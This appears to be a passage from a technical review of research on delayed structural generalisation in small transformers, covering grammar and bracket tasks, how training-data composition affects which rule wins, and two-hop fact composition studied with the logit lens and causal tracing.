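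Tense inflection has a different weakness. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the first noun in this dataset is always the subject of the main verb. A network that always makes the verb agree with the first noun will get "my zebra by the yaks swims" right without using sentence structure.

Ahuja and colleagues' sequence-to-sequence networks may have learned this shortcut. These networks scored almost as well as the language models on tense inflection, but their internal representations looked quite different. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify each word's grammatical category, such as singular noun, from the network's final layer. It was right 99% of the time for the language model and only about 50% of the time for the sequence-to-sequence network.

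### Medium depth works best

Murty and colleagues compared networks of different depths by counting the seeds whose OOD accuracy crossed 80% at some point in training. The count therefore includes any network that learned the structural rule and later lost it. On question formation and tense inflection, most seeds crossed this threshold at medium depth, while very shallow and very deep networks did so rarely or never. They call this pattern an inverted U.

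A network could be too shallow because finding the main verb of a sentence may take several steps, with each layer building on the results of the one before. The failure of deep networks is harder to explain, since they have more than enough layers. They may need longer training, as every network had the same limit of 300,000 training steps and the unsuccessful runs might have succeeded later. The deeper networks also had more weights, because layers had the same width in every network, so depth was not the only thing that varied.

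### Three measurements inside the network

Murty and colleagues then looked for an internal property that would identify the successful depth. They took measurements every 3,000 steps at the shallowest depth, the best depth, and the deepest at which any seed had succeeded.

One candidate was the weight norm, which earlier work had linked to ordinary grokking. It measures the overall size of the weights $\theta_i$:

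$$\lVert\theta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i \theta_i^2}.$$

They adjusted it for the number of layers so that they could compare networks of different depths.

They also measured attention sparsity, which is high when each position takes its information from only a few others. If a position gives a share $a_j$ of its attention to token $j$, the entropy of its attention is

$$H(a)=-\sum_j a_j\log a_j.$$

The entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one token, and about 2.08 if it is spread evenly over eight. Sparsity is the negative of the average entropy, so its highest possible value is zero.

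The last candidate, tree-structuredness, comes from *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). A grammatical tree divides a sentence into phrases, and those phrases into smaller ones. If a network builds up a sentence from such phrases, it should represent a phrase such as "the dogs that do wait" the same way whatever the rest of the sentence contains.

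To test this, they compute two vectors for every span of neighbouring words. The vector $v_p$ represents span $p$ when the network reads the whole sentence. For $\tilde v_p$, they block attention from the span to the words outside it, usually from a chosen layer onwards. The distance $d(v_p,\tilde v_p)$ then shows how much the span's representation depends on its surroundings. For a sentence $S$ and a possible tree $T$, they add up the distances for all the spans in the tree:

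$$C(S,T)=\sum_{p\in T} d(v_p,\tilde v_p).$$

A search finds a tree $\hat T$ with a low total, and the score is the amount by which it beats a random tree, averaged over sentences:

$$t_{\text{score}}=\operatorname{mean}_S\left[\mathbb{E}_T\,C(S,T)-C(S,\hat T)\right].$$

For example, "dogs chase cats" has two possible trees, one that groups "chase cats" and one that groups "dogs chase". Suppose the distance is 0.1 for "chase cats" and 0.4 for "dogs chase". The other spans are the same in both trees and cancel out, which leaves an average of 0.25 for a random tree and 0.1 for the better tree. The score is the difference, 0.15. The comparison with random trees matters because a network that ignored context completely would have a distance of zero for every span and so would fit every tree perfectly. The comparison gives such a network a score of zero.

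Weight norm, sparsity and tree-structuredness all increased during training, whether or not the network generalised. On both grammar tasks, only tree-structuredness was highest at medium depth, the successful depth. Murty and colleagues describe the other two properties inconsistently. They write in the introduction that weight norm and sparsity increase with depth, but report in the results section that the shallow networks had the highest values.

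### Does tree structure explain the switch?

The comparison covers only three depths per task. If a property had nothing to do with generalisation and its values were randomly ordered, it would still be highest at the middle depth one time in three. The agreement between the two tasks strengthens the evidence, but they have similar sentences and the same network design. Comparing successful and unsuccessful seeds at the same depth would be more convincing, because nothing else about the networks would differ.

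Murty and colleagues also compared the trees they extracted from each network with the grammatically correct ones. The match was reasonably close at every depth, which is puzzling because some of these networks failed the OOD test. McCoy and colleagues had found that networks with a built-in tree structure generalised reliably only when they received the correct tree for each sentence. In the transformers, having roughly the correct tree was not enough for generalisation. The successful depth differed from the others in how closely the networks' computation followed their trees.

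A network may also contain the structural rule before its answers follow it. Ahuja and colleagues found that after about 9,000 training steps, a language model scored 5% on the withheld questions. When they switched off some of its attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer), the remaining network scored 100%. They used 100 out-of-distribution examples to choose the heads, but the same procedure failed on networks with random weights, so the selection alone can't explain the result.

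Other evidence does connect tree-structuredness with generalisation. In their 2022 paper, Murty and colleagues followed four-layer networks through training on COGS and on a set of questions about US geography. On both datasets, tree-structuredness predicted OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy did. This comparison holds depth constant, but it mixes early and late checkpoints, and two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. In addition, the sequence-to-sequence networks that may have used the first-noun shortcut had high OOD accuracy even though their tree-structuredness was low throughout training.

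To establish that tree-like structure causes the switch, researchers would have to change how tree-like a network is and see whether the switch comes sooner. *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (Nandi, Manning and Murty, 2025) describes a training method that encourages tree structure and could be used for this test.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studied a simpler choice between two rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right.

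| String | Equal-count rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and ID validation |
| `())` | False | False | Training and ID validation |
| `())(` | True | False | OOD test only |

A network that follows the equal-count rule scores 0% on the OOD test, and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%. A network that labels everything false also scores 100%, and many networks lean towards "false" early in training. The OOD score is therefore informative only once ID accuracy is high.

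The networks had one to three layers and were trained on 200,000 different strings, five times each. All reached at least 99% ID accuracy. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled on a rule if its OOD accuracy stayed at 20% or below, or at 80% or above, for almost all of the remaining training. Some networks settled on the equal-count rule at about the same time as they learned the ID examples. Those that settled on the nesting rule often did so much later, which Li and colleagues identify as structural grokking.

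Only 53% of the networks settled on either rule. Twenty-eight finished with at least 90% OOD accuracy, and only three labelled every OOD string correctly. All the runs ended after a million training examples, so nobody knows how many of the others would have generalised with more training.

Depth had a similar effect in the grammar tasks. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. The best depth evidently depends on the task and the network. Following the 2023 study, Ahuja and colleagues used six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection.

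### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues mainly aimed to predict which rule a network would follow on OOD strings by examining it only on ID ones. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention when the network reached the end of a string. In some heads, the amount of attention cleanly separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings.

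Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head got more than half of the OOD strings right. But about a third of the networks that got more than half right had no such head, so the method missed them.

Much of this could have been predicted from the training settings. Li and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 50%. On held-out networks, a predictor using the presence of a hierarchical head scored 85%, while one using only depth, width and weight decay scored 95%. The heads were the better predictor when the test networks had a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the data used to fit the predictors, scoring 73% compared with 54% for the settings.

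They repeated the analysis on 79 question-formation networks that differed essentially only in their seeds, looking for heads that attend to the main verb's auxiliary just before the question begins. The published figures imply that about 45 of the 59 networks with such a head chose the correct auxiliary on most OOD questions, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one. The head therefore helps predict OOD performance even among networks of the same depth, but it is far from a reliable predictor.

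Li and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the behaviour they predicted. In the bracket networks, they forced every head to spread its attention evenly. This lowered OOD accuracy in networks whose heads consistently favoured the positions that break the nesting rule. Another kind of hierarchical head favours those positions only when the string's last bracket is one of them, and OOD accuracy rose in networks with this kind. The presence of these heads had predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, yet they made it follow the rule less well. Tree-structuredness could likewise reliably predict the structural rule without helping to produce it.

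The intervention reduced ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, so testing it on ID strings alone would have missed most of its effect. In the question-formation networks, disabling the predictive heads changed mean OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point.

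## How training data decide which rule wins and how steadily

Networks with the same design and training set can end up following different rules, and some keep switching between rules until training ends. Qin and colleagues attribute both problems to competition during training between sentences that favour the word-order rule and sentences that favour the structural rule. To test this, they varied the mix of sentences and, in the main experiments, trained 50 networks with different seeds on each mix.

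### Sentences that favour each rule

A centre-embedded sentence has one clause between the subject and verb of another, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table." In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", any extra clause comes at the end.

A language model has to predict every word of these sentences, including the verb. In a right-branching sentence, the noun just before the verb is often enough to choose between "is" and "are". In the centre-embedded example, that noun is "cabinet", which gives the wrong verb form. The inserted clause can also take many forms and lengths, so a word-order rule would need a separate case for each, while a rule that links each verb to its own subject covers them all. Qin and colleagues argue that centre-embedded sentences therefore push a network towards tree structure.

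In question formation, this push has to come from the statements that the network copies unchanged, since the training questions contain no centre-embedded sentences. Qin and colleagues kept the same questions throughout and changed only the copied statements:

| Copied statements | Accuracy on the withheld questions |
|---|---|
| None | No seed above 75% |
| Centre-embedded only | High: most networks follow the structural rule |
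| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | Consistently 0% |
| Right-branching only | About 25% |

Networks reached 100% validation accuracy even with no copied statements or only right-branching ones, but they did not learn the structural rule.

They did not learn MOVE-FIRST either, since that would have given 0%. Guessing among four auxiliaries would give 25%. Adding 1% of centre-embedded statements lowered accuracy to 0%, so a network apparently needs some experience of these sentences before it can apply even the wrong rule to them. The comparison between 1% and 100% centre-embedded statements is therefore the most informative, because both groups of networks had seen the structure but learned opposite rules.

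Replacing just 1% of the centre-embedded statements with right-branching ones made the structural rule much less likely. The competition account doesn't obviously predict this, because the 50,000 question examples in every mix already begin with statements that are not centre-embedded.

Tense inflection allows a more direct test, because centre-embedded sentences can appear in the task itself as long as the subject and the nearest noun are both singular or both plural. Qin and colleagues varied the share of these sentences in the training data and tested two types of sentence on which the rules disagree. Networks favoured the structural rule on centre-embedded test sentences whatever the training mix. The other type included sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", which count as right-branching because "behind the peacocks" is not a clause. Networks favoured the structural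 rule on these only if a large share of the training sentences was centre-embedded. A network can therefore follow sentence structure in one construction and word order in another, and a single OOD score would not show the difference.

The type of embedded clause also mattered in this task. Clauses like "that unlock the cabinet", where the keys are the subject of both verbs, favoured the structural rule more strongly than clauses like "that the bear uses". In question formation, the two types worked equally well.

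### Measuring how steady a run is

Qin and colleagues measure instability by total variation, the average change in OOD accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|.$$

Here $T$ contains every checkpoint after the first, so a run with five checkpoints has four changes to average. Two invented runs illustrate the calculation:

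| | OOD accuracy at five checkpoints | Changes (points) | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 96%, 98%, 99%, 100%, 100% | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 point |
| Oscillating | 20%, 80%, 30%, 90%, 40% | 60, 50, 60, 50 | 55 points |

Total variation depends on how often the experimenter measures. Keeping only every second checkpoint of the oscillating run leaves 20%, 30% and 40%, and the TV falls to 10 points. TV also doesn't distinguish a sudden rise from a gradual one, because any run that climbs from 0% to 100% without falling has a TV of 25 points over five checkpoints.

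Across the training mixes, the steady runs ended near 0% or 100%, as expected of a network that applies one rule throughout. An intermediate score means that the network is applying different rules to different questions. If the network gives the two candidate auxiliaries similar scores, a small change in the weights can reverse many answers at once, and the training questions don't prevent this. This could plausibly explain the swings, but total variation alone can't confirm it.

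Training runs were steady more often when one type of sentence dominated the mix than when the mix was balanced. Even on a balanced mix, some seeds settled on a rule.

### What an average over seeds hides

Suppose a second network scores 80%, 30%, 80%, 30% and 90% at the same five checkpoints as the oscillating run. The average of the two is 50%, 55%, 55%, 60% and 65%, which looks like slow, steady progress, although neither network improved steadily.

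When Qin and colleagues trained networks on the original question-formation data, every run had 0% OOD accuracy when its training loss levelled off. OOD accuracy then began to rise, but it swung widely in many runs and was still swinging at the end of some, even though the learning rate fell throughout training. Validation accuracy stayed steady. The final OOD scores fall into two clear groups only after the unstable runs are removed.

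Differences between seeds can also make gradual progress look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that abrupt improvements with model size can come from a gradual change in the proportion of seeds that succeed. If that proportion rises from 40% to 60% and each network scores either 0% or 100%, the mean rises by 20 points but the median jumps from 0% to 100%.

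### How many sentence structures a network needs

The number of different structures in the training data matters as well as their type. Qin and colleagues define diversity as the number of distinct syntax trees. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same tree, so they count as one.

Every training set had 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, and only the number of trees among the statements varied. The experiment measured the total variation for each set and the share of the 50 seeds that ended above 95% or below 5%, which counted as commitment to a rule.

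| Distinct trees | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Steady training, but no general rule |
| About 5 to 20 | OOD accuracy oscillates |
| 50 or more | Networks reliably settle on the structural rule |

Qin and colleagues call the low-diversity regime memorisation, but the networks memorise sentence patterns rather than individual sentences. After training with a single syntax tree, networks applied the structural rule to withheld questions with the same or a similar tree, but guessed on those with very different trees. Steady training therefore does not prove that a network has learned a general rule.

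The same three regimes appeared when 99% of the copied statements were right-branching and the other 1% varied in structure, but here the most diverse sets led to the word-order rule. Diversity made networks settle on a general rule, and the balance between sentence types determined which rule it was.

Ahuja and colleagues had found a similar effect in subject–verb agreement. When they cut the sentence types from 120 to 12 but kept the number of sentences the same, networks chose the right verb about half the time, showing no preference for either rule. Changing the networks' depth did not help.

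Their Bayesian comparison of grammars also gave a different result on the smaller set. A crude grammar that lets any category of word follow any other best balanced simplicity and fit, with a log-probability of −172, compared with −203 for the phrase-structure grammar and −220 for the word-order one. With so few sentence types, describing their structure did not improve the fit enough to make up for the extra rules.

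### Does competition cause the delay?

Qin and colleagues claim that competition between the two groups of sentences produces structural grokking. They argue that the competition keeps training unstable, so the structural rule can still take over later, whereas a network trained without it learns one rule or the other immediately.

The attention-head experiments by Ahuja and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the two rules compete. Besides the subnetwork that followed the structural rule from about 9,000 steps, they found one that followed the word-order rule and was detectable from about 6,000. At 15,000 steps, the full network scored 30% on the withheld questions, while the structural subnetwork scored 100% and the word-order one 0%. Both subnetworks remained detectable for most of the rest of training. Much of the delay therefore seems to come after the structural subnetwork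 has formed, while the word-order one still influences the answers.

Ahuja and colleagues then added 10,000 examples that fit only the structural rule to the 100,000 ambiguous ones. The full network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and the researchers could no longer find a word-order subnetwork, even after trying 128 settings for the search. When they instead added examples that fit only the word-order rule, no structural subnetwork appeared. Ambiguous data thus seem necessary for the two subnetworks to coexist. But the added structural examples directly teach the network how to handle cases where the rules differ, so its quick success is no longer OOD generalisation.

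The results for networks with a single attention head per layer don't fully fit this account. The search usually found neither subnetwork in them, yet they averaged about 70% on the withheld questions, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer. Either they solve the task in another way or switching off whole heads is too crude to separate the two rules.

The outcome also depends on what a network is trained to predict. Ahuja and colleagues also trained networks to choose a question's first auxiliary from a list, or to fill in auxiliaries hidden from a question. Neither objective led to reliable structural generalisation in question formation, even when the researchers varied the networks' depth, width and number of heads. By contrast, a recurrent network did generalise when trained as a language model.

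None of these experiments measures how the length of the delay depends on the mix. Qin and colleagues report final accuracy and total variation for each mix, but not when each run crossed the ID and OOD thresholds. Their results show that the data affect which rule a network learns and how steadily the network follows that rule. To show that competition also determines the length of the delay, they would need to report, for every mix, when each run crossed the thresholds and which runs never did.

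Ahuja and colleagues say the cause of the delay remains unclear. Their simplicity argument doesn't explain it, as Qin and colleagues point out. If the structural rule is the simpler description of the data, it is not obvious why networks learn the word-order rule first.

### When the training data contain counterexamples

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) studied a task in which, unlike in question formation, a shortcut fails on some training examples. A network is given five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and must classify their sum as odd or even. The shortcut checks only whether the largest number is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, then tested the networks only on examples where it gives the wrong one.

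| Shortcut correct in training | Two layers, two heads: seeds that generalised | One layer, one head: seeds that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| 70% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| 90% | 23 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In the two-layer networks, a more reliable shortcut made the correct rule more likely to emerge. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a network has learned the shortcut, the examples it gets right have almost no loss and stop affecting the weights, so the exceptions dominate training. By the end, the training signal from the exceptions was about 17 times as strong as that from the other examples in the two-layer networks. But it was also about 9 times as strong in the one-layer networks, which stayed on the shortcut, so a strong signal from the exceptions isn't enough for the correct rule to emerge. The effect of depth reversed on one of the other three tasks.

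When the shortcut was correct on 90% of the examples, accuracy on the exceptions took between a few hundred and more than 10,000 epochs to begin rising, depending on the seed. The counts include every run that reached 100% accuracy at any measurement, though some of these later got worse.

Changing how often the correct rule holds has a more predictable effect. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small language models on children's stories after changing different fractions of the instances of "an" before vowels to "a". Final accuracy on the "an" rule was 96% with none changed, 67% with half, 29% with three-quarters and 0% with all of them changed. These edits make the rule false for part of the training data, whereas in Chou and Hoang's task the correct rule always fits all the training data and only the shortcut's reliability changes.

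### Delays from under-represented groups

A shift between training and test data need not involve two competing rules. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) created artificial data with four classes, each made up of two clusters of points. They removed some training examples from one cluster in each class but kept the test set balanced. In one example, a training set of 2,000 has 84 points from each reduced cluster and 416 from each of the others.

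With the reduced clusters completely removed from training, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. Putting back even a few of their examples was enough for it to rise late, after the training loss had converged. The late rise also occurred with 4,000 or 5,000 training examples if the imbalance was severe enough. With balanced sampling, it shrank as the training set grew.

In a second dataset, clusters of the same class were closer to one another than to clusters of other classes. Networks generalised late even to clusters that were absent from training, presumably because the neighbouring clusters provided enough information. Whether a network needs examples of a cluster to generalise to it therefore depends on how similar that cluster is to those in the training data.

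Carvalho and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is a key cause of grokking, and that strong regularisation only amplifies it. Their experiments don't fully separate the two explanations, because every network started with weights eight times their normal size, a setting that earlier work had linked to grokking. Their results are mainly for feed-forward networks, though they report similar patterns in a two-layer transformer. Their definition of late generalisation compares test accuracy only with training accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish an ID delay from an OOD delay. They also could not predict how long the delay would last.

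A much simpler model does allow some prediction. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, analysed a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, given by $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}+b=0$. Late in training, only the points nearest the ideal boundary, called support vectors, have much effect. If one class has many more of them, they pull the offset $b$ away from its ideal value of zero, towards a constant $b_\infty$. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ keep growing, roughly in proportion to $\log t$, so the boundary's distance from its ideal position is eventually about

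$$\frac{|b|}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}\approx\frac{|b_\infty|}{\lVert\hat{\mathbf{w}}\rVert\log t},$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed vector determined by the support vectors. Halving this distance means doubling $\log t$, which means squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. The classifier can therefore get every training point right long before it does well on test points close to the boundary. In this model, the imbalance in the training data directly affects the length of the delay, but nobody has derived a similar formula for a transformer switching between two rules.

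## Two-step reasoning and where a transformer stores its facts

A network that settles on MOVE-FIRST has learned the wrong rule for English. By contrast, the transformers that Wang and colleagues trained to chain two facts learned the right rule and applied it to new chains, but they failed completely on chains made from certain facts. They seem to have failed because of where they stored those facts. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, and the layers that had to use the facts did not contain them.

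### Atomic facts, inferred facts and the bridge

Wang and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, and gave each entity 20 relations to randomly chosen entities. This produced 40,000 atomic facts, each comparable to "Barack's wife is Michelle". An inferred fact follows from two atomic facts that share an entity:

$$(h,r_1,b)\ \text{and}\ (b,r_2,t)\ \Rightarrow\ (h,r_1,r_2,t).$$

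If the question is when Barack's wife was born, the head $h$ is Barack, the bridge $b$ is Michelle and the tail $t$ is 1964. The network receives $h$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ as three tokens and must output $t$ without first writing down $b$. Researchers call each of the two lookups, from $h$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $t$, a hop.

The training set contained all 40,000 atomic facts (38,000 ID and 2,000 OOD) and 273,600 inferred facts in which both hops were ID. In the OOD test, both hops were OOD facts, which the network had seen only individually.

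An eight-layer transformer passed 99% training accuracy after about 14,000 steps, and until then its ID accuracy had never exceeded 9.2%. ID accuracy became nearly perfect after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. OOD accuracy was still zero when the run ended at 2 million steps. Larger networks needed fewer steps to generalise in distribution, and models needed more steps when each entity's name was split into two tokens, but neither change raised OOD accuracy above zero.

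This run ended before any OOD generalisation appeared, so the OOD delay, if there is one, is longer than about 1.3 million steps. The accuracy curves cannot show whether another million steps would have helped, so Wang and colleagues examined what the network had learned.

### The logit lens and causal tracing

After each layer, a transformer has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, for every position in the sequence. To produce an answer, it normalises the last layer's hidden state and compares it with a vector for each token, which gives every token a score, or logit. The logit lens applies this output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. If the highest-scoring token at the "wife" position after layer 5 is "Michelle", the hidden state contains the bridge in a form that the output step can decode.

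That does not show that the network uses the bridge to reach its answer. Causal tracing tests this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a normal input, such as "Barack, wife, born in", and record its hidden states.
2. Change one token so that the answer changes, for example "wife" to "mother", and record the hidden states again.
3. Rerun the original input, but replace one hidden state with its counterpart from the changed input, and let the network finish its computation.

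If the answer changes in the third step, the replaced state influences the answer. A state's causal strength is the share of examples, from 0 to 1, in which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it on 300 training chains at several points in training.

### A lookup in the lower layers and another in the upper layers

Both methods pointed to layer 5 as the dividing line. The lower layers look up Barack's wife and leave "Michelle" in the hidden state at the position of the first relation. They also carry "born in" forward at the position of the second relation. The upper layers combine these two states to look up 1964.

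When the network had just fitted its training set, the bridge could already be read at layer 5 with the logit lens. The causal strength of that state was very weak then, but it grew substantially during the long delay before ID generalisation. The second relation also became easier to read at layer 5. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly recalls an answer directly from the three input tokens, and that the second hop develops slowly in the upper layers.

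The same circuit explains the OOD failure. When asked only for Michelle's birth year, the network can look up the fact in its lower layers. In a two-hop question, the bridge appears only at layer 5, and the computation cannot go back to the layers below, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact. Training favours making this copy only for ID facts, because OOD facts never appear as second hops during training.

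On OOD chains, the hidden states at layer 5 contained the correct bridge and the correct second relation, so the failure came after that layer. Kohli and colleagues saw the same pattern in their eight-layer transformer. Training for longer would not obviously fix this, because adding the missing copies of facts would not correct any training error. Networks that reuse the same layers for both hops can avoid the problem, since they need only one copy of each fact.

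### How much each solution has to store

Wang and colleagues explain the long ID delay by counting the facts that each solution must store. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts, $A_{\text{ID}}$ the number that are ID, and $\phi$ the number of inferred training facts per ID atomic fact. Then

$$N_{\text{mem}}=A+\phi A_{\text{ID}},\qquad N_{\text{gen}}\le 2A.$$

The memorising circuit stores every training fact separately. The generalising circuit stores each atomic fact in the lower layers, and stores it again in the upper layers if it appears as a second hop in training.

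| | $\phi=7.2$ | $\phi=18$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred training facts | 273,600 | 684,000 |
| Stored by the memorising circuit | 313,600 | 724,000 |
| Stored by the generalising circuit | at most 80,000 | at most 80,000 |
| Memorising total divided by 80,000 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| ID generalisation | Nearly perfect after about 50 times the steps needed to fit the training set | 96.7% before training accuracy levels off |

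According to the theory of circuit efficiency, training gradually favours a solution that achieves the same accuracy with less complexity. A higher ratio increases the generalising circuit's advantage, and at a ratio of 18, ID generalisation is hardly delayed.

The limit of 80,000 is slightly too high. Only the 38,000 ID facts ever appear as second hops, so the generalising circuit needs at most 78,000 items. The other 2,000 are the copies that OOD chains require. Storing them would use more of the network's capacity without improving its answers on the training data, so the pressure that leads to ID generalisation, if anything, hinders OOD generalisation.

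The count correctly predicts which setting generalises sooner, but not by how much. Another possible reason for the difference is that the network trains on more examples of each fact when $\phi$ is higher. Every inferred fact has one second hop, so $\phi$ is also the average number of times each ID fact appears as a second hop. The training set contains about 38% of the roughly 722,000 possible ID chains at $\phi = 7.2$ and 95% at $\phi = 18$.

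Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed increases both totals in proportion, so by this count it should not change the relative advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this at a ratio of 9. The gap between the training and ID curves stayed about the same when measured in epochs, and they concluded that the composition of the data matters rather than its size. But a larger training set has more steps per epoch, so the same gap in epochs takes more steps.

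When the ratio is low, even ID generalisation can fail. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used 10,000 atomic facts and 10,000 chains, with all the chains built from half of the facts. By the same count, memorising requires storing 20,000 items and the general solution up to 15,000. Over 3,000 epochs, a standard eight-layer transformer's accuracy never exceeded 1.2% on OOD chains and stayed below 32% on ID chains. It had not learned to chain even the facts used in the training chains, so its OOD accuracy is weak evidence of where it stored the other half. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) extends the ratio to real-world facts and treats it as a minimum requirement for each relation, although the threshold depends on the network.

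A network can also fail to reach the more compact solution. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on questions about fictional people. In one version, where each person had four relations to other people, memorising every two-hop answer would take twice as much storage as the general solution, not counting the names. Yet some small networks memorised the two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity, barely learned the single facts and never generalised. To improve, they would have had to forget some memorised answers first, which would have raised the loss.

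### When the network can look up both facts at once

If a missing second copy causes the OOD failure, the model should generalise OOD on a task that doesn't need that copy. Wang and colleagues found one such task, comparing attribute values. They created 1,000 entities with 20 attributes, such as age, each with 20 possible values. An atomic fact gives one entity's value for one attribute. An inferred fact states whether one entity's value is lower than, equal to or higher than another's, such as one person being younger than another.

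As before, the network learned all the atomic facts but saw comparisons only between the 90% that were ID. This time it generalised to comparisons between OOD facts, again long after it had fitted the training set.

Comparing two ages takes two lookups, and neither depends on the result of the other. The network looks up both values in its lower layers, at the positions of the two entities, and compares them in its upper layers. The upper layers only have to compare values, and they do so in the same way whether a value comes from an ID or an OOD fact. A standard transformer can therefore combine facts that it has only seen individually, if the task lets it look them up in parallel.

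In a harder version of the task, the network never saw the OOD entities' values and had to work them out from a small sample of comparisons with ID entities. It scored 99.3% on questions about two OOD entities, which required several steps of deduction, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It also got most of the missing values right when asked for them directly.

### An unfamiliar fact can come first but not second

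Both hops in the original OOD test were unfamiliar, so a network that could handle one unfamiliar hop would still have scored zero. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used data with the same numbers of facts but tested all four combinations separately:

| First hop | Second hop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ID | ID | Generalises after the network has memorised the training set |
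| OOD | ID | Generalises later still |
| ID | OOD | Fails |
| OOD | OOD | Fails |

Training therefore had three stages: memorisation, ID generalisation, and a slower stage in which the model began to use OOD facts as the first hop. The third stage is delayed OOD generalisation in a standard transformer, on a test that the earlier study did not include. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment for 3.5 million steps. Accuracy passed 80% when only the first hop was OOD, but stayed close to zero whenever the second hop was OOD.

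Ye and colleagues tested whether a fact must appear as a second hop in training by removing every training chain that used certain ID facts in that position. The network still saw these facts singly and as first hops. It failed on new chains that used them as second hops, but its accuracy on other chains was unaffected. Without training as second hops, these ID facts behaved like OOD facts. Among the facts that did appear as second hops, the network learned the more frequent ones sooner, which supports the idea that practice with each fact contributes to the effect of the ratio.

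### Moving a bridge from one question to another

Causal tracing shows that a hidden state affects the answer, but not what the state represents. Ye and colleagues therefore moved hidden states between unrelated questions, a method they call cross-query semantic patching. Suppose one question is when Barack's wife was born and another is who employs Ada's teacher. They would replace the hidden state at "teacher" with the one at "wife". If the network then outputs Michelle's employer, the state represents Michelle in a form that the second hop can use, whatever the original question was.

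This worked mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation, which matches the earlier circuit. It almost never worked during memorisation, even though the logit lens already recovered the bridge from an ID fact in 92% of cases, so the bridge was readable well before the network could use it.

For OOD facts, the share of readable bridges rose from 68% during memorisation to 81% during ID generalisation and 99.8% in the last stage, roughly following the improvement in accuracy. But when Ye and colleagues passed the hidden state through the remaining layers before reading it, they recovered 98.6% of OOD bridges during ID generalisation, when the network could not yet use them.

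The reverse can also happen. In one experiment, the network was trained on ID facts only inside chains. At first it could state some of these facts when asked for them singly, but it lost this ability even as its accuracy on new chains kept rising. A network can apparently use a bridge that it no longer represents in a readable form.

### Clusters of similar hidden states

Since readability did not explain the stages, Ye and colleagues looked at whether the network represented the same bridge in the same way across questions. They measured this with cosine similarity:

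$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Michelle can be the bridge in many chains, because several atomic facts lead to her. For each bridge, Ye and colleagues averaged the layer 5 hidden states produced by ID facts to find their centre. The ID cohesion score is the average cosine similarity between these states and the centre. The OOD alignment score compares hidden states produced by OOD facts with the same centre.

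ID cohesion rose with ID accuracy, and OOD alignment rose later, along with accuracy on chains whose first hop was OOD. Many quantities rise during training, so this is weak evidence of a causal link. A larger network with 1.5 billion weights provides a better test, because its accuracy on those chains fluctuated widely. OOD alignment fluctuated with it.

In the same network, ID cohesion levelled off well before ID accuracy did. A consistent representation of the bridge is therefore not enough, because the network also has to learn the second hop.

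### Why first-hop success may be an artefact

A transformer cannot attend to later tokens, so at the word "wife" it can use only "Barack" and "wife". Its hidden state there is identical whether the question ends at that word or continues with "born in". Training on the single fact therefore shapes the same state that two-step reasoning would need. For this reason, Ye and colleagues don't regard the success with unfamiliar first hops as a sign that the network has learned to apply its rule to new facts.

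Chains of ID facts train the upper layers to use the cluster of hidden states that represents Michelle. When an OOD fact that leads to Michelle appears alone, the network must also answer "Michelle", and the fact's hidden state gradually moves into that cluster. The upper layers can then complete the chain if they have a copy of the second fact. Ye and colleagues call this an artefact of representational alignment because it depends on the two types of question starting with the same tokens.

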